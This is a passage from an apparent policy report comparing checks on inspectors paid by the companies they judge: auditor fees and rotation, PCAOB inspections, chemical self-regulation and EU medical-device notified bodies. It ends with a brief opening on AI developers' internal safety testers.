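T is total accruals, A is the previous year's total assets, ΔR is the change in revenue, and P is the value of property, plant and equipment. Researchers estimate a, b and c from other companies in the same industry. The remainder, e, counts as "discretionary" accruals. A large value suggests manipulation, but it may also mean the company had an unusual year.

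*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compared 15 academic measures of audit quality with the confidential results of inspections by the PCAOB and by accounting firms themselves. Only a few of the measures, including restatements and the audit fee, agreed with both sets of inspections. Many studies of auditors therefore rely on measures that inspectors would not recognise as signs of a bad audit.

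### Fees for other services

The ban on other services arose from a worry that an auditor who earns large consulting fees from a client will hesitate to upset it. US companies had to start disclosing these fees in early 2001, and two teams soon tested whether the worry was justified.

In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used the fee disclosures of roughly 3,000 companies. Those that paid their auditors more for nonaudit services had larger discretionary accruals and more often reported profits just above analysts' forecasts, the result a manager adjusting the figures would aim for. Higher audit fees were associated with less of both. However, the working paper, by Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002), found no link between nonaudit services and meeting other profit targets, where one would also be expected if auditors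 were giving way in general.

Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed unexpectedly high fees for non-audit services. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that the researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a worse audit. The price drop shows that investors feared worse audits, but the audits may not have been worse.

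DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked instead at going-concern opinions and found no link between these opinions and fees for other services, audit fees or total fees. Their measure is closer to a unit member's refusal to sign, because a going-concern opinion is a warning that the client badly wants to avoid and that may frighten its lenders. DeFond and his colleagues suggested that fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation keeps auditors honest.

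The study might have missed a moderate effect. It covered about 1,150 companies in financial trouble, of which just under 100 received a first going-concern opinion. If half the companies bought many non-audit services and half bought few, the usual sample-size formula gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if auditors gave the opinion to about 10.5% of one group and 6% of the other. If consulting fees had led auditors to withhold one in five of the opinions they would otherwise have given, the study would probably have missed it. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises a similar possibility, that research finds no link because the usual measures are too weak to reveal one.

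The positive result also has a weakness, because companies choose how much consulting to buy. Those that buy a lot may be growing fast or reorganising, and either can produce unusual accruals without any leniency from the auditor. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted the accruals for each company's performance. They found no link between the share of fees from non-audit services and accruals that raised profits, the kind a compliant auditor would be expected to allow.

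Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested the ban more directly in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*. They obtained confidential fee data from accounting firms for the years before the Act and compared companies that later restated their accounts with similar ones that did not. Fees for two of the services Congress banned, accounting system design and internal auditing, had no reliable link with restatements. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors restated less often, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the business from the tax work.

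Overall, these studies give little reason to think that an extra fee from the client usually changes the auditor's opinion. They are weaker evidence about the client's power over the auditor, because every auditor in the samples depended on the client for the audit fee itself, which leaves no auditors paid by someone else to compare them with. The researchers in Gujarat could make that comparison, and the difference was large.

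### Changing the partner every five years

The effects of rotating audit partners are easier to study than the effects of fees because the law sets the date of rotation. A company that must change partners in the fifth year is not doing so because the audit is going badly.

Supporters of rotating audit partners expect the new partner to take a fresh look, while opponents expect knowledge about the client to be lost. The same argument arises over rotating unit members, whose inside knowledge is the main reason for delegating to them.

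*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used an unusually direct measure from China, the corrections that auditors made companies accept before publishing their accounts. Outsiders normally never see these corrections. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, and also in the old partner's last year, most likely because the departing partner knew a colleague would soon read the files.

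The most useful result for the FAA is that the prospect of review by a successor seems to have made auditors more careful while they still held the job, much as a random back-check is meant to. An ODA unit could get some of this benefit by telling each engineer that another member will take over certain files on a fixed date, even if both stay in the unit.

The American evidence on partner rotation is less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied audits from 2008 to 2014. Their sample covered 2,385 rotations and about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). Those clients made up about 85% of the value of the US market. They found no evidence that audits got worse over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. After a rotation, audit fees fell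 and hours rose, but both changes later reversed. Firms also had the next partner shadow the current one before the handover, which would preserve some knowledge of the client but make the new partner's view less fresh.

One result might favour rotating audit partners. Companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a change of partner. If those restatements corrected accounts from earlier years, the new partner may have been finding the old partner's mistakes.

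*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) reached a more negative conclusion. It found lower-quality accounts in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially at larger clients. Part of that gap may exist because departing partners were unusually careful at the end, as the Chinese data suggest, but the simpler explanation is that new partners take time to learn.

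None of these studies found clear evidence that long service corrupts a partner's judgement. But they cover only relationships that the law limits to five years, and the partner may know throughout that the firm will keep the client. They provide little evidence about an engineer who has spent fifteen years at one manufacturer.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz could measure audit hours in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017) because the PCAOB gave them confidential data. According to the working paper, the PCAOB reviewed the study for confidential information but not for its results. The FAA could offer researchers its ODA records on the same terms.

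### Internal auditors who hope to become managers

An internal auditor who expects to move into management has the career most like a unit member's. *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) reports that most of the 500 largest US companies regularly move internal auditors into operating jobs. The practice gives future managers a broad view of the business, but it also means that an auditor may soon work for the person whose department he or she is auditing.

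Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs, then compared the accounts of companies that rotated internal auditors in this way with those of companies that did not. Reporting quality was significantly lower at the companies that rotated them. The gap was smaller where the internal audit department kept the same head, where the audit committee supervised the department closely, or where management gave it clear direction.

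Messier, Reynolds, Simon and Wood (2011) found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground for managers. In an experiment, external auditors considered internal auditors at such companies less objective, though no less competent. The higher fees presumably pay for checks that external auditors would otherwise have left to internal auditors.

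These results suggest that the hope of promotion can influence a checker even if no manager mentions it. They do not prove it, because companies that use internal audit as a training post may also care less about their accounts in general, and auditors who stay only briefly have less time to learn the work. Unit members usually have long experience, so only the concern about promotion applies to them.

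The independence of the head of internal audit also matters. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes heads who come from the finance department and expect to return to it, working under the same finance chief before and after. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, wants the audit committee to help choose and evaluate the head, and to look closely at audits of the head's former department. It also suggests that the head report to someone outside that department.

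A manufacturer could adopt similar rules for an ODA unit at little cost. Its independent directors could approve the choice of ODA administrator, and it could bar programme managers from hiring a unit member for a year after the member last made a finding on their programme. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

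In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013, published 2015) used confidential data to score companies' internal audit departments on criteria that professional bodies use, mainly the staff's competence and their objectivity, including whom they report to. Misconduct by managers, such as fraud, bribery or misleading disclosure, was less likely at companies with higher-scoring departments. This held after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

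This is the best statistical sign that employees can usefully check their own company. But the score combines skill with independence, so it cannot show whether an expert with weak protection does better than a well-protected novice, which is roughly the choice between a unit member and a junior FAA engineer. The auditors may also not explain the difference, since well-run companies may both hire good internal auditors and have honest managers. The sample contains only discovered misconduct, so if weak audit departments let more of it stay hidden, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

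### Whether inspection improves audits

Some foreign companies listed in the United States use auditors at home, and several countries long refused to admit PCAOB inspectors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries refused for their own reasons rather than because their auditors were bad, which makes the comparison fairer than most, although they may differ in other ways from countries that admitted inspectors.

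Investors also appear to trust accounts more when a regulator inspects the auditors. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies for which the American inspections began at different times. After inspections started, share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in reported profits, which suggests that investors gave the figures more weight.

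Aobdia (2018) used confidential PCAOB records to study what happens after an inspection. Accounting firms spent more hours on audits in which inspectors had found a deficiency, and there were signs that they also did extra work for other clients. This is consistent with the incentive model. It also partly fills a gap left by the Gujarat experiment, because the clients in this study still paid their auditors.

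The PCAOB's inspectors read the audit file and assess whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, but they do not usually repeat the audit. An engineer's file can be complete even when the engineer's judgement is wrong, so the FAA would need to redo some of the analysis as well as read the paperwork.

### The fall in deficiency rates

When PCAOB inspectors conclude that an auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, they record what they call a Part I.A deficiency. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the share of audits with such a deficiency:

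| Accounting firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (the Big Four) | 20% | 8% |
| All six US firms in global networks | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The rates do not estimate how many audits in general are deficient, because inspectors choose audits largely by risk and only some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). A deficiency also need not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the US audit profession's own association, the Center for Audit Quality, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement.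 That is somewhat reassuring, but an auditor who skipped the evidence is also less likely to have found an error that would require a restatement.

Inspectors found deficiencies in about 50 of 255 Big Four audits in 2024 and 20 of 256 in 2025. Kramer puts the odds of a change that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. At Ernst & Young, the deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The firm told Ho and Flook that the decline was a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and people.

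Kramer suspects that the inspectors or their superiors became more lenient. Extending the trend of earlier years would have given the Big Four a rate of 14% to 17%. Firms can confidentially challenge a draft report before publication, and the Ernst & Young report was dated nine weeks after the earliest of the four. The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at Ernst & Young, according to the announcement of his appointment by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), which supervises the PCAOB. Kramer concedes that his explanation is speculative and that he has no evidence that anyone removed a deficiency improperly.

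The other rates don't settle the question. Small US firms with no obvious political influence also improved greatly, which is evidence against special favours for the Big Four but is consistent with a general softening. Foreign members of the same global networks did slightly worse under the same inspectors, which is evidence against both a simple relaxation by inspectors and an improvement due to technology the networks share. In Canada, whose regulator has had no comparable upheaval, the share of inspected files with significant problems fell from 34% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, according to the regulator (CPAB, 2026). Some improvement is therefore probably real, but Canada saw no second sharp fall in 2025.

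A lower deficiency rate may mean better audits or weaker inspection. The PCAOB could find out which by giving a random sample of 2024 and 2025 audit files to inspectors who do not know the year or the original result. The FAA has the same difficulty interpreting "comparable" findings at Boeing.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The regulator whose inspections these studies credit has lost some of its independence. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. According to Kramer, the SEC then replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. One law firm told accounting firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspectors' conclusions.

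The PCAOB's disciplinary actions also fell to 37 in 2025, from 51 the year before, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) adds that 98% of the fines came before the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July.

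The PCAOB still has its legal powers. *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a federal court ruled in the board's favour in a case that arose from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors. In November the board adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

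The PCAOB is changing its inspections in a way that the FAA's critics would recognise. Logothetis wants inspectors to look less at individual audits and more at each firm's system of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). In June the PCAOB also proposed dropping its requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate those systems (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Reviewing systems is cheaper and may reveal causes that a single audit file would not. But most of the evidence that inspection works comes from years when inspectors examined individual audit files, and it may not hold if they examine far fewer.

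### Chemical companies that policed themselves

An industry that regulates itself has no outside inspector. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US chemical industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989 the association required its members to commit to principles and codes of practice on pollution and safety. At first the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalty for members who fell behind.

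Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that US factories must file with the government to compare members' factories with other chemical factories of similar size and type from 1987 to 1996. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong, which suggests that some joined to protect their reputation.

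Companies chose whether to join the programme, so members might have done even worse without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for that choice and still found that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants.

The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. The results may differ because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while air pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a manufacturer should be fairly good at policing faults that would soon hurt its own business, and worse at policing those that harm others or cause damage only after the current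 managers have left. The FAA could use that distinction when it decides which findings to keep rather than delegate.

### When self-policing is real

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what distinguishes companies that are serious about regulating themselves from those that are not. They followed industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that promised to police themselves then complied better.

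Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can draw on a company's willingness to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The size of these effects is uncertain because plants with a poor record may have differed in ways that the data do not show, and regulators do not inspect at random. The effect of inspection also fits the industry-body models, in which members police themselves more strictly when the government is ready to step in. A threat seems to help more when it applies to the whole industry than when it is the reason one company signs up.

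These findings make the FAA's policy of watching a company less closely once it has a good record look riskier, because close watching may have helped produce that record. Boeing adopted its main reforms to the ODA unit after two crashes, an act of Congress and the loss of its authority to issue certificates. Short and Toffel would expect the weakest follow-through under such conditions, so the FAA has most reason to keep up heavy inspections when a company has recently promised to police itself.

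## Medical-device notified bodies: court cases, inspections and reform

Having someone else employ the people who check a manufacturer's products can loosen the manufacturer's hold on them. Europe has done this for medical devices since the 1990s. Before selling a pacemaker, a hip joint or a breast implant there, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that European states appoint to assess devices. The notified body employs the assessors, but the manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

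### Choosing and paying a notified body

EU law sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. Manufacturers themselves certify most devices in the lowest class, such as sticking plasters. For anything riskier, the manufacturer applies to a notified body whose appointment covers that type of device. The body may be in another country. Its auditors visit the factory to check the quality system, the procedures for designing, making and testing products. Specialists review the technical file, including the evidence that the device works safely in patients. They examine the files of the riskiest devices individually and only a sample of the rest. If the notified body approves, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the device and can sell it throughout the EU. The auditors then return, normally once a year.

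In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, a government agency, makes this decision. Cohen (2012) draws this contrast for high-risk implants in *Notified bodies*.

A notified body's assessor is in some ways much freer than a unit member. The manufacturer cannot dismiss the assessor or hold back a promotion, and if the assessor rejects a design, the notified body loses at most one of its many clients. But the notified body's managers, who do control the assessor's career, know that the client can leave. The assessor also sees the factory for only a few days a year, whereas a unit member works there.

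A manufacturer's threat to leave its notified body is less credible when notified bodies are scarce. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) describes a shortage in the first years under the current rules. A manufacturer that has queued for a certificate is unlikely to leave over a difficult question. By October 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices, and manufacturers no longer saw capacity as the main problem, so the threat is presumably more credible again.

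According to the evaluation, notified bodies also refused 1,149 applications, but about 83% of the refusals were for three fairly administrative reasons: the device fell outside the body's appointment, the application was incomplete, or the manufacturer had put the product in the wrong category. In a survey, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate. Notified bodies have an interest in blaming manufacturers for delays, but the answers suggest that their assessors find fault with a lot of their customers' paperwork.

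### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP declared that it filled its implants with approved medical-grade gel, but for years it filled many of them with industrial silicone. As many as 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014).

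The fraud was able to continue because nobody tested the finished implants in a laboratory and the auditors always told PIP when they were coming. Notified bodies already had the power to arrive unannounced, but across Europe they normally gave notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

The EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003. That brought closer scrutiny of the design, which was of little use against a factory that did not follow it. In aviation terms, the failure was in checking that each product matched the approved design, which is the job of the inspectors who issue airworthiness certificates.

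An unusually high rate of implant ruptures exposed PIP. The authorities seem to have learned of only a few of the ruptures, but the French regulator saw a trend in surgeons' reports and recalled the implants on 29 March 2010. In 2014 the EU's scientific committee found no convincing reason to remove intact PIP implants.

The PIP case shows that a separate employer does not guarantee an effective check. It is much less clear that an internal inspector would have done better. Some PIP employees must have known which silicone went into the implants, which TÜV Rheinland did not, but they worked for the man who ordered the concealment. An employee with a unit member's right to call the regulator might have ended the fraud within months, or might have kept quiet like everyone else. PIP had no such employee, so the case does not show which would have happened.

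### What the courts decided

PIP became insolvent, so many women sued its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, instead. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000. According to a case note by Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, she argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

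In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in case C-219/15, that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that notified bodies have some discretion over how they work, as long as they act with due diligence. The EU directive did not itself give patients a claim for damages, so national law governed that question. The German court dismissed Mrs Schmitt's claim a few months after the ruling.

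A duty that begins only when evidence appears depends heavily on who receives the evidence. Reports of ruptured implants went to national regulators. It was only after the scandal that the Commission asked member states to ensure that manufacturers' contracts required them to pass such reports to their notified body. In 2014, data protection rules still kept notified bodies out of the European database of incidents. A notified body that made no surprise visits and saw few incident reports could therefore comply with the ruling and learn almost nothing.

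French courts have disagreed about the same audits. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court set that reversal aside in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, leaving courts to decide what individual women were owed. These cases depend on whether a notified body broke a legal duty to the patient, which national laws define differently. A judgment for or against TÜV Rheinland is therefore weak evidence of how its audits compared with those of other notified bodies.

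### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012 journalists from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested notified bodies by posing as representatives of a Chinese device company. They took an invented all-metal hip joint, the Changi, to 14 of them in five countries. They had modelled it on a joint that its manufacturer had recalled for safety reasons. They stated in their dossier that tests had shown the Changi releasing potentially toxic levels of metal, according to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*.

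Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic nevertheless gave the device provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative told the reporters that the notified body was on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients, and its fee depended on whether the device passed. The directive then in force required that inspectors' pay not depend on their results. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) calls the office block in Seoul where one meeting took place an unlikely place to certify implants for European patients.

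Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* quotes a spokesman for SGS, a large testing company, who said that SGS would have caught the problem in its technical review and refused the CE mark. ITC, a Czech notified body, said it had complied with the law. SGS's defence is plausible for a notified body that had only discussed prices with a new customer, but weak for one that had read the dossier and approved the design, even provisionally.

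The test shows that some notified bodies were willing to approve a dangerous design, but not what share of them were. If exactly two of the 14 were willing, and the journalists had picked the 14 at random, the true share among all notified bodies could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%. But the journalists may well have started with bodies known to be accommodating. No one gave the same dossier to government reviewers or to a manufacturer's own engineers, so the test does not show that either group would have been stricter.

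A manufacturer with a bad device needs only one lenient notified body, however, because one certificate opens the whole European market. Suppose each notified body had only a 10% chance of approving the Changi. A manufacturer that could try 14 of them in turn would have a 77% chance of at least one approval. The rules on switching therefore matter as much as the average quality of the notified bodies. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and under the current Regulation it must declare any earlier refusal when it applies to a new one. The FAA's interference rules do not cover the similar case in which one engineer declines to approve the data and a colleague signs instead.

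### What the government inspectors found

Before the PIP scandal, each country supervised its own notified bodies. In early 2013, joint teams from the European Commission and several member states began inspecting them, at first with the notified bodies' consent. By the end of 2014 the teams had carried out 25 inspections in 23 countries, according to the Commission's *PIP Action Plan*.

By May 2014 the teams had found between five and 20 faults at every notified body they had visited, and major faults in about half the countries. The most common problems were missing evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical data, and too little sampling of the files for medium-risk devices. Only five of the first 22 notified bodies inspected had ever made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so but had not used it.

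Some notified bodies had to suspend or restrict their work while they corrected the faults, and one lost its appointment. Several others stopped certifying devices in 2013, before anyone had announced an inspection of them. An earlier review by the member states had led to corrections or restrictions in at least eight countries, and one notified body had asked to give up its appointment.

The number of notified bodies has fallen since. MedTech Europe's *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018), by the device industry's trade association, counts 87 in 2012 and 59 in July 2018. Of the 51 that held appointments in October 2025, six were new, so only about 45 had carried over from the old system. Some left for reasons other than bad certification. Britain's departure from the EU removed several large notified bodies, and others may have decided that the new requirements cost too much. Even so, the suspensions,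 restrictions and withdrawn appointment within 18 months suggest that inspectors found faults worth acting on.

The inspections are better evidence than the scandals, because the teams visited notified bodies in nearly every country instead of waiting for a disaster. But they examined procedures, and a notified body's records of its assessors' qualifications do not establish whether the devices it certified are safe. Financial auditors' files have the same limitation. Estimating the rate of bad certificates would require reassessing a random sample of certified devices.

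### The 2017 Regulation

The EU replaced the old directive with Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Its rules for notified bodies answer the failures at PIP quite closely:

- **Independence:** A notified body and its staff may not make, sell or own the devices they assess, or advise the manufacturer on them. Staff pay may not depend on the results of assessments.
- **Rotation:** As a general rule, a lead auditor may not take part in audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
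- **Unannounced audits:** Auditors must make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material the company bought match the quantities it used, much the check that Mrs Schmitt said TÜV Rheinland should have made.
- **Government re-assessment:** A joint team of national and Commission experts examines each notified body before its appointment, and again at intervals afterwards.

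The ban on advice is stricter than the FAA's rules for unit members, who may help a colleague plan a test and then judge the result. The rotation rule requires a change of assessor but lets the notified body keep the client, as American law does for financial auditors. The EU did not remove the central conflict of interest, because manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. In Gujarat, by contrast, a reform of pollution audits assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool.

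The EU has since relaxed some of the checks. A 2013 Commission recommendation suggested surprise audits at least every three years, compared with every five now. Joint teams originally had to re-assess each notified body three years after its appointment and every fourth year after that, as the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) explains. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reports a plan to extend both intervals to five years, and the change took effect in 2023.

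There was a shortage of notified bodies, partly because careful vetting is slow. Those for medical devices have waited an average of 1,041 days to be appointed under the Regulation, although the most recent waited 745.

The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that oversight remains uneven, because national authorities monitor notified bodies in different ways and without direct central supervision. It also found that no major safety crisis has occurred since the Regulations came in. This is weak evidence that the reforms work, because some high-risk devices can stay on the market under their old certificates until the end of 2027, and some medium-risk ones until the end of 2028. PIP's fraud also went on for many years before anyone noticed, so a similar one could be under way now.

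### The person responsible for compliance

Notified bodies check a manufacturer from outside, but Article 15 of the Regulation also requires every manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance" inside the company. This position is the closest European parallel to a unit member's. The person must have a relevant degree and a year's experience, or four years' experience without the degree. They must ensure that the company checks devices properly before release, keeps the technical file up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. Small companies may use someone from outside.

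The person does not have to do these tasks personally. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, argues in *Qualified person* that anyone with this responsibility must have disciplinary powers over the staff who do the work. This is sensible advice, because an employee who is responsible for incident reports but cannot make anyone write them mainly serves to take the blame.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the person responsible for regulatory compliance "shall suffer no disadvantage within the manufacturer's organisation" for doing the job properly, whether or not they are an employee, as reproduced in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 15*. Before the Regulation, German law already gave similar protection to the safety officers that device companies had to appoint.

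| | Unit member | Notified body's assessor | Person responsible for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Usually the manufacturer | The notified body | Usually the manufacturer |
| Makes an official decision? | Yes, for the FAA | Yes, for the notified body | No |
| Who approves the choice of person? | The FAA | The notified body | Only the manufacturer |
| Manufacturer's main lever | Pay and promotion | Taking its business elsewhere | Pay and promotion |
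| Main protection | Ban on interference, which the FAA reviews | A separate employer | Ban on any disadvantage |

The European wording is in some respects better than the American. "No disadvantage" should cover being passed over for a pay rise, which the FAA's list of reprisals may miss. BSI, a large notified body, interprets the phrase as covering both financial and professional harm in *Have you identified your person responsible for regulatory compliance*.

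But Article 15 contains no procedure for using the protection. It sets no deadline for investigating a complaint, does not require the company to tell a regulator, and names no penalty. An employee who loses a promotion will probably have to go to a national labour court and show that it was because they properly performed these duties. The employer can reply that they did not perform them properly. The FAA's process for unit members is slow and imperfect, but it at least creates a record outside the company.

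That lack of a record also makes the protection hard to evaluate. Manufacturers do not have to report disputes with their responsible persons, so Europe has no equivalent of the 34 allegations that the US inspector general could trace through Boeing and the FAA. The small number of court cases could mean that companies respect Article 15 or that employees do not think it worth invoking. American laws against retaliatory firing reduced workplace injuries, so legal protection can change what happens at work, but those laws gave workers a definite claim against the employer.

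A researcher could get some evidence from EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, where manufacturers have had to register the name of their responsible person since May 2026. If companies replaced these people unusually often in the year after a recall or a serious incident, that would suggest that they are penalised for doing the job. Some would have left because they had done it badly, so the researcher would also need to interview a sample.

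### The revision proposed in December 2025

Manufacturers complained for years that the Regulation was slow and expensive, and some withdrew devices for small groups of patients. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission responded with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which it expects to save more than €3 billion a year. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted simplifications with no workable alternatives.

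The proposal would remove the five-year limit on certificates and have notified bodies review devices periodically instead. They would be less involved in assessing low- and medium-risk devices. Surveillance audits would take place every two years, and auditors could routinely do them remotely, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, also lists limits on unannounced audits.

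Fewer routine audits might do little harm, since PIP passed them for years. If the Commission had paired the cut with more surprise visits, the system could have become cheaper and harder to deceive. Cutting surprise visits as well is much harder to defend. Remote audits are a particular worry, because an auditor on a video call sees only what the company chooses to show.

The proposal would also strengthen supervision by having experts from the Commission and other member states join the regular monitoring of notified bodies, which each country now does alone. The Commission could charge fees for this work.

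The proposal would remove the detailed qualification requirements for the person responsible for compliance, and small companies' outside experts in that role would no longer have to be "permanently and continuously" available. This would save small companies money but also let a manufacturer appoint someone who lacks the knowledge to challenge its engineers. Congress, by contrast, set minimum qualifications for unit members after the 737 MAX crashes.

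Notified bodies said in April 2026 that the changes would increase the risk to public health (Yeo, 2026, *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*). They are paid for audits, so they would lose business if the proposal passed. They also know best what audits find, and could make a much stronger case by publishing how often their unannounced audits have found something that an announced one missed.

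In July the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file proposed more than 130 amendments, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026). Some would simplify the rules further, while others would restore duties for manufacturers. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It supports simpler procedures, especially for small companies, but insists that patient safety standards must not fall, as the Romanian news site Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The revision cannot become law until Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, so the 2017 rules still apply.

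## AI developers' internal safety testers

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to find out whether those models are dangerous. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, an internal safety tester might check whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network or mislead its own users. The results inform the decision whether to release the model. These testers resemble engineers who make regulatory findings for a manufacturer, because the company that wants to sell the product pays the people who judge it. But neither the United States nor the European Union requires official approval before a developer releases a model, so most testers do not act on a regulator's behalf.

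### From test scores to published reports

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company first identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, such as contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and then sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. In hacking, a model in the lowest tier helps mainly with known methods of attack, while one in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

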